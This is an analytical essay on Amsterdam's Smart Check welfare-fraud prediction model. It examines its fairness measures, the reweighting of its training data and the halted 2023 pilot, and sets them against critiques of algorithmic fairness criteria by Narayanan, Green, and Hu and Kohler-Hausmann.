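Each of the last three rows divides the same number of wrongly flagged people by a different total. Hertweck and Heitz (2021) also suggest reading group criteria generally this way, as comparisons of decisions about a particular part of the population.

The base rates are not in the table, but the last two rows imply them. Dividing the third row by the fourth gives the share of each group that needed no investigation:

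Dutch: 13.70 / 25.86 = 53%, so the base rate is about 47%

Non-Dutch: 17.68 / 43.88 = 40%, so the base rate is about 60%

These rates are far too high for ordinary applicants, since caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population in the usual process. The figures most likely describe the training and test data. The training data came from people the city had already chosen to investigate, and more than half of them were labelled "investigation-worthy". Base rates of 47% and 60% fit that share if at least a quarter of the sample is non-Dutch. However, the third row's ratio of 1.29 is close to the 30% gap Lighthouse reports in a later trial on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, which suggests the figures could come from that trial instead. The two datasets may also just have had similar gaps.

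The choice of dataset matters because Dutch applicants do worse on only one measure, the share of flags that are wrong, and that share depends on the base rates. If 7% of each group needed investigating and each group's error rates stayed the same, about 89% of the flags on Dutch applicants and 91% of those on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong. Non-Dutch applicants would then do worse on all four measures.

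### Whose burden did the city equalise?

The city chose the third measure, the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants, because it considered unnecessary investigations harmful and wanted each group to bear that harm equally. It rejected the second measure as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. The city's guide for developers, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), similarly treats wrongful suspicion as the main risk in fraud prediction, though it also states that no definition of fairness is universally accepted.

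Dividing by all applicants measures the burden on a group as a whole, including members who did need investigating, rather than the risk to someone who didn't. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure from 17.68% to 13.70% with the base rates unchanged, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

The city's measure makes sense if wrongful investigations harm a whole community, for instance by making its members afraid to apply. If the objection is that they wrong innocent individuals, the false positive rate is a better measure. Officials spoke of spreading the burden evenly, which could refer to either concern.

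Neither measure counts the people the model missed, and being missed can harm them. An applicant whose mistake goes unnoticed may have to repay the money later, and the city hoped Smart Check would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection. By the figures above, the first model missed 56% of the Dutch applicants who needed investigating and 41% of the non-Dutch ones, so if catching a mistake early helps the applicant, Dutch applicants benefited less.

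### Reweighting and the pilot

In the trial on recent applications, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

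To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among applicants who had not, it did the reverse. This brings the groups' base rates closer together in the training data. For example, suppose two equally large groups have the base rates of 47% and 60% derived above. Weights of 1.13 and 0.89 on the applicants who had needed investigating, and of 0.88 and 1.16 on the rest, would make both base rates 53%.

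Reweighting therefore treats the recorded difference between the groups as something the model should not learn, which resembles the worldview "we're all equal". This assumption may have been right, since the labels came from past investigations that could have been biased. But when the city tested its caseworkers, they wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones, which does not obviously support the assumption.

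The method worked on the city's chosen measure, making Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. However, the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes.

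The pilot ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. (It lasted from April to July 2023 according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse.) Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also increased the number of investigations, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

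Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data where half the cases were suspicious. The reversal is harder to explain. Both the model and the applicants changed between the first trial and the pilot, so comparing the two cannot show that reweighting caused it. Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 13.5% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 16.5%, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

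In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.) He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to refine it.

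The model's failure to find more errors was a good enough reason to stop. The reasoning about bias is less convincing, because the city rejected the model partly over a gap between groups, then went back to the process it was meant to replace, in which caseworkers' mistakes had also fallen more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision".

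### Does a gain on one measure always cost another?

Even when base rates differ, the impossibility theorems allow several gaps to shrink together, as the city's own figures can show. Lighthouse therefore overstates the trade-off when it concludes from the reweighting that reducing bias on one measure "will always result in increased bias according to another" and presents this as a mathematical guarantee whenever base rates differ.

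Suppose the city had cancelled a random 22.5% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. Alternatively, suppose a better document check had kept every correct flag but cleared many of the wrongly flagged people in both groups, leaving 60 wrongly flagged per 1,000 Dutch applicants and 80 per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. The table gives the non-Dutch figure minus the Dutch figure, in percentage points.

| Gap | First model | Random cancellation | Better document check |
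|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 18.5 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | −6.3 | −6.3 | −3.9 |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

Random cancellation narrows three of the gaps and leaves the fourth unchanged. But the city would miss another 80 cases per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and the groups would differ more in how many unflagged people needed investigating. The better check narrows all four gaps and spares people in both groups an unnecessary investigation. It is unknown whether such a check existed, but an official who believed that every gain must bring a loss elsewhere would have had no reason to look for one.

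The claim accurately describes what this reweighting did. Changing the weights gave the model no new information about anyone, and such methods often replace one gap with another.

### Would equal rates have made Smart Check acceptable?

Some of Smart Check's critics would have rejected it even with equal rates. Its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and other variables. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input. Yet in March 2022 the council had asked the city to end the experiment. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate. The four measures don't address that objection, because they compare groups with each other rather than comparing the scheme with having no scheme.

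Narayanan generalizes this kind of complaint. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed would still need a justification, and equal error rates would not justify it. In his view, asking whether an algorithm is fair is close to a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole system of rules, officials and remedies that decides what happens to people.

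Part of Narayanan's case concerns whether hiring software predicts job performance. Its makers advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, no maker has let outsiders test its predictive validity. Journalists found that one tool, Retorio, scored the same video interview much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Software like this could treat every group alike and still waste applicants' time and demean them. It is also used mostly for low-paid jobs, and an audit of a single employer's tool would not detect that disparity.

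He also stresses the right to appeal. In the Dutch childcare scandal, parents had to fight accusations that often rested on faulty data. Smart Check had better safeguards on paper. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. But a false positive rate would be the same whether a wrongly flagged person could correct the mistake with a phone call or had to wait months without money.

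Institutions can also change a score's effects. When courts in Kentucky began using risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties increased releases more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants and its release rate rises by 10 percentage points for each group, while an urban county has 500 of each and its rate rises by 2 points for each. Across both counties, the release rate then rises by about 7 points for white defendants and 3 for Black defendants. An audit of the scores alone would not reveal this difference.

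The Kentucky case also suggests a reply to Narayanan. One would find the disparity by comparing release rates by race, and the criteria can be applied to human decisions as well as software. Amsterdam applied its measure to both caseworkers and the model. Much of Narayanan's argument therefore counts more against auditing an algorithm in isolation than against the criteria themselves.

An algorithm's statistics also match what happens to people more closely in some cases than in others. The match is weaker where judges may ignore a score. In Amsterdam, a wrong flag meant that an enforcement officer took up the file of someone who needed no investigation, so the number of wrong flags was a fairly good measure of harm.

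His point about validity and appeals still holds despite this reply, and so does a point about politics. Narayanan thinks the acceptable size of a gap is a question for democratic debate, because "fixing" discrimination always involves trade-offs between people's interests. Amsterdam's council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after years of development. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said afterwards that the city had never decided what it meant by bias or when profiling was justified.

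Narayanan recognises why officials avoid such questions. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract and discover them only by choosing between actual policies. Training a model to meet a criterion requires officials to state their values first. However, a table of several measures for each candidate model would give them the kind of concrete choice Lindblom had in mind. The criteria could therefore also help with this problem.

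### Changing what surrounds the decision

Green instead distinguishes formal from substantive fairness. Formal fairness concerns only whether the institution treats like cases alike at the moment of decision. Substantive fairness also takes in the social hierarchies that made the cases differ and the consequences for people who get an unfavourable decision. He argues that even a perfectly accurate risk score, which would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute, would send more Black defendants to jail and so punish communities for conditions that injustice had created.

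Green proposes three steps. An institution first asks whether the disparities in its data reflect a social hierarchy and whether its decisions make that hierarchy worse. If either is true, it looks for two kinds of reform. A "relational" reform reduces the disparity that feeds into the decision, for example through better housing and schooling. A "structural" reform reduces what people lose when a decision goes against them. Finally, the institution asks whether an algorithm would help. For bail, Green suggests detaining fewer people, whatever their risk, and offering support to those at high risk. He cites places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and observed no rise in reoffending.

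In Amsterdam, an upstream reform might simplify the rules so that claimants, who have to document every change that could affect their benefits, have less to get wrong. A downstream reform would make investigations less harmful. Suppose an unnecessary investigation takes ten hours of an applicant's time. Under the first model, the average loss would have been 1.8 hours per non-Dutch applicant and 1.4 per Dutch applicant. If the city cut each investigation to two hours, the averages would fall to about 0.35 and 0.27, and the gap would shrink by four fifths with no change to any error rate.

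De Zwart made a more radical suggestion, asking why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A false positive would then be an unneeded offer of help, and unequal error rates would matter much less.

Green describes his approach as an escape from the impossibility of fairness. Upstream reform does escape it if it makes base rates equal, because the criteria then no longer conflict. Downstream reform leaves the conflict in place but lowers the stakes. Both take time and usually need powers that the person running the classifier lacks. Amsterdam's spokesperson, for example, said that national law requires municipalities to punish mistakes. Meanwhile, caseworkers have to decide which of this week's applications to investigate, and Green's three steps do not cover how to distribute the errors.

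He accepts part of this. He thinks formal criteria are the right tool when neither the disparity nor the decision involves a social hierarchy, and he says his approach expands existing methods rather than replacing them. He also says it offers no precise roadmap.

### Can an audit separate race from everything else?

Another challenge concerns the groups that the criteria compare. Some criteria are causal tests of whether a decision would have been different if the applicant's race or sex had been different and everything unconnected with it had stayed the same. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that such tests rest on a mistaken idea of what a social group is. In a causal diagram, sex is one variable, with arrows leading to others such as occupation or income, and the assumption is that any arrow could be changed without changing the rest.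 This implies that sex exists on its own and then produces effects in the world.

In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society. The expectation that women will care for children, for example, is part of the social position that the word "woman" refers to, rather than a separate consequence of being female. The same argument applies to race. If one removes everything that gives a racial category its social meaning, only something like skin colour remains, and the effect of changing that alone would not explain why racial discrimination is such a serious wrong.

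*The Fairness Handbook* recommends a test of this kind, in which a developer changes one input and checks how the result changes. If a life-insurance model charges much more when a customer's travel history lists "Lebanon" instead of "Italy", it may be biased by nationality or ethnicity. The test shows what the model responds to, but it cannot isolate the effect of ethnicity, because family visits abroad may be part of belonging to a migrant community. The number of addresses on an Amsterdam applicant's file raises the same difficulty. One auditor might hold frequent moves constant as a neutral fact, while another might treat them as part of a migrant's position in the city's housing market.

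One could answer that a category can have social meaning and still be useful in a causal question. An employer who rejects a résumé with one name and accepts the same résumé with another has reacted to something, and courts need to know what. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can accept that the employer reacted to the name, but they argue that the experiment doesn't settle whether the reaction was discrimination, which depends on what the name signifies and how the employer ought to treat it.

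Their argument is weaker against the four measures in Amsterdam. Comparing false positive rates for people with and without Dutch nationality requires only a record of who is in each group, not an imaginary applicant with a different nationality. The difficulty returns when an auditor tries to explain the gap. An auditor who says that assets and addresses "account for" it must already have decided that these facts are separate from group membership, and cannot make that decision from the data.

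### Criteria as diagnostics

A defender of the criteria can accept much of this and make a weaker claim for them. In their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call equal error rates a meaningful measure, but they regard every fairness metric as at best a diagnostic that might reveal discrimination in the wider system, and say that nobody should treat one as a constraint to satisfy. On this view, an unequal error rate is a reason to investigate the system, and equalizing the rates does not remove any discrimination that produced the difference.

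Amsterdam's measurements exposed a problem in the first model before it affected anyone, revealed a pattern in the caseworkers' decisions, and caught the reversal within months. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency used a simple risk profile that contributed to indirect discrimination in its checks on students. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) uses that case to test a method for detecting such bias when an institution has no data on people's demographic groups. Narayanan himself names a few cases where attention to disparities led to a remedy, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener.

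Amsterdam's trouble began when it started treating a diagnostic measure as a target. Reweighting closed the gap in one set of data but didn't show why the gap existed. The labels might have been biased against migrants, a few of the 15 features might have been proxies for migration background, or the groups might really have differed in how often their applications contained errors. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and only the first clearly supports reweighting. The handbook's advice was to return to earlier stages of development and fix the cause of a disparity.

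Still, an institution that has to decide whether to launch a system cannot treat a measure purely as a diagnostic. Smart Check's developers knew that the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the bias, so for them the measure was a constraint. Using a measure as a diagnostic also requires judging which gaps deserve investigation. Amsterdam acted on the nationality gap but did not check how its model treated parents, so the widening gap for parents was found only when Lighthouse checked.

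A diagnosis also needs better evidence than a record of whom officials chose to suspect. In 2024 Groot Wassink told the council, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, that the city would try adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affected enforcement. The letter does not mention Smart Check, but random checks would supply the outcomes missing from Smart Check's training data, those for people nobody had suspected. With enough random checks, the city could estimate how often each group's applications contain errors, and test its caseworkers and any future model against the same evidence.
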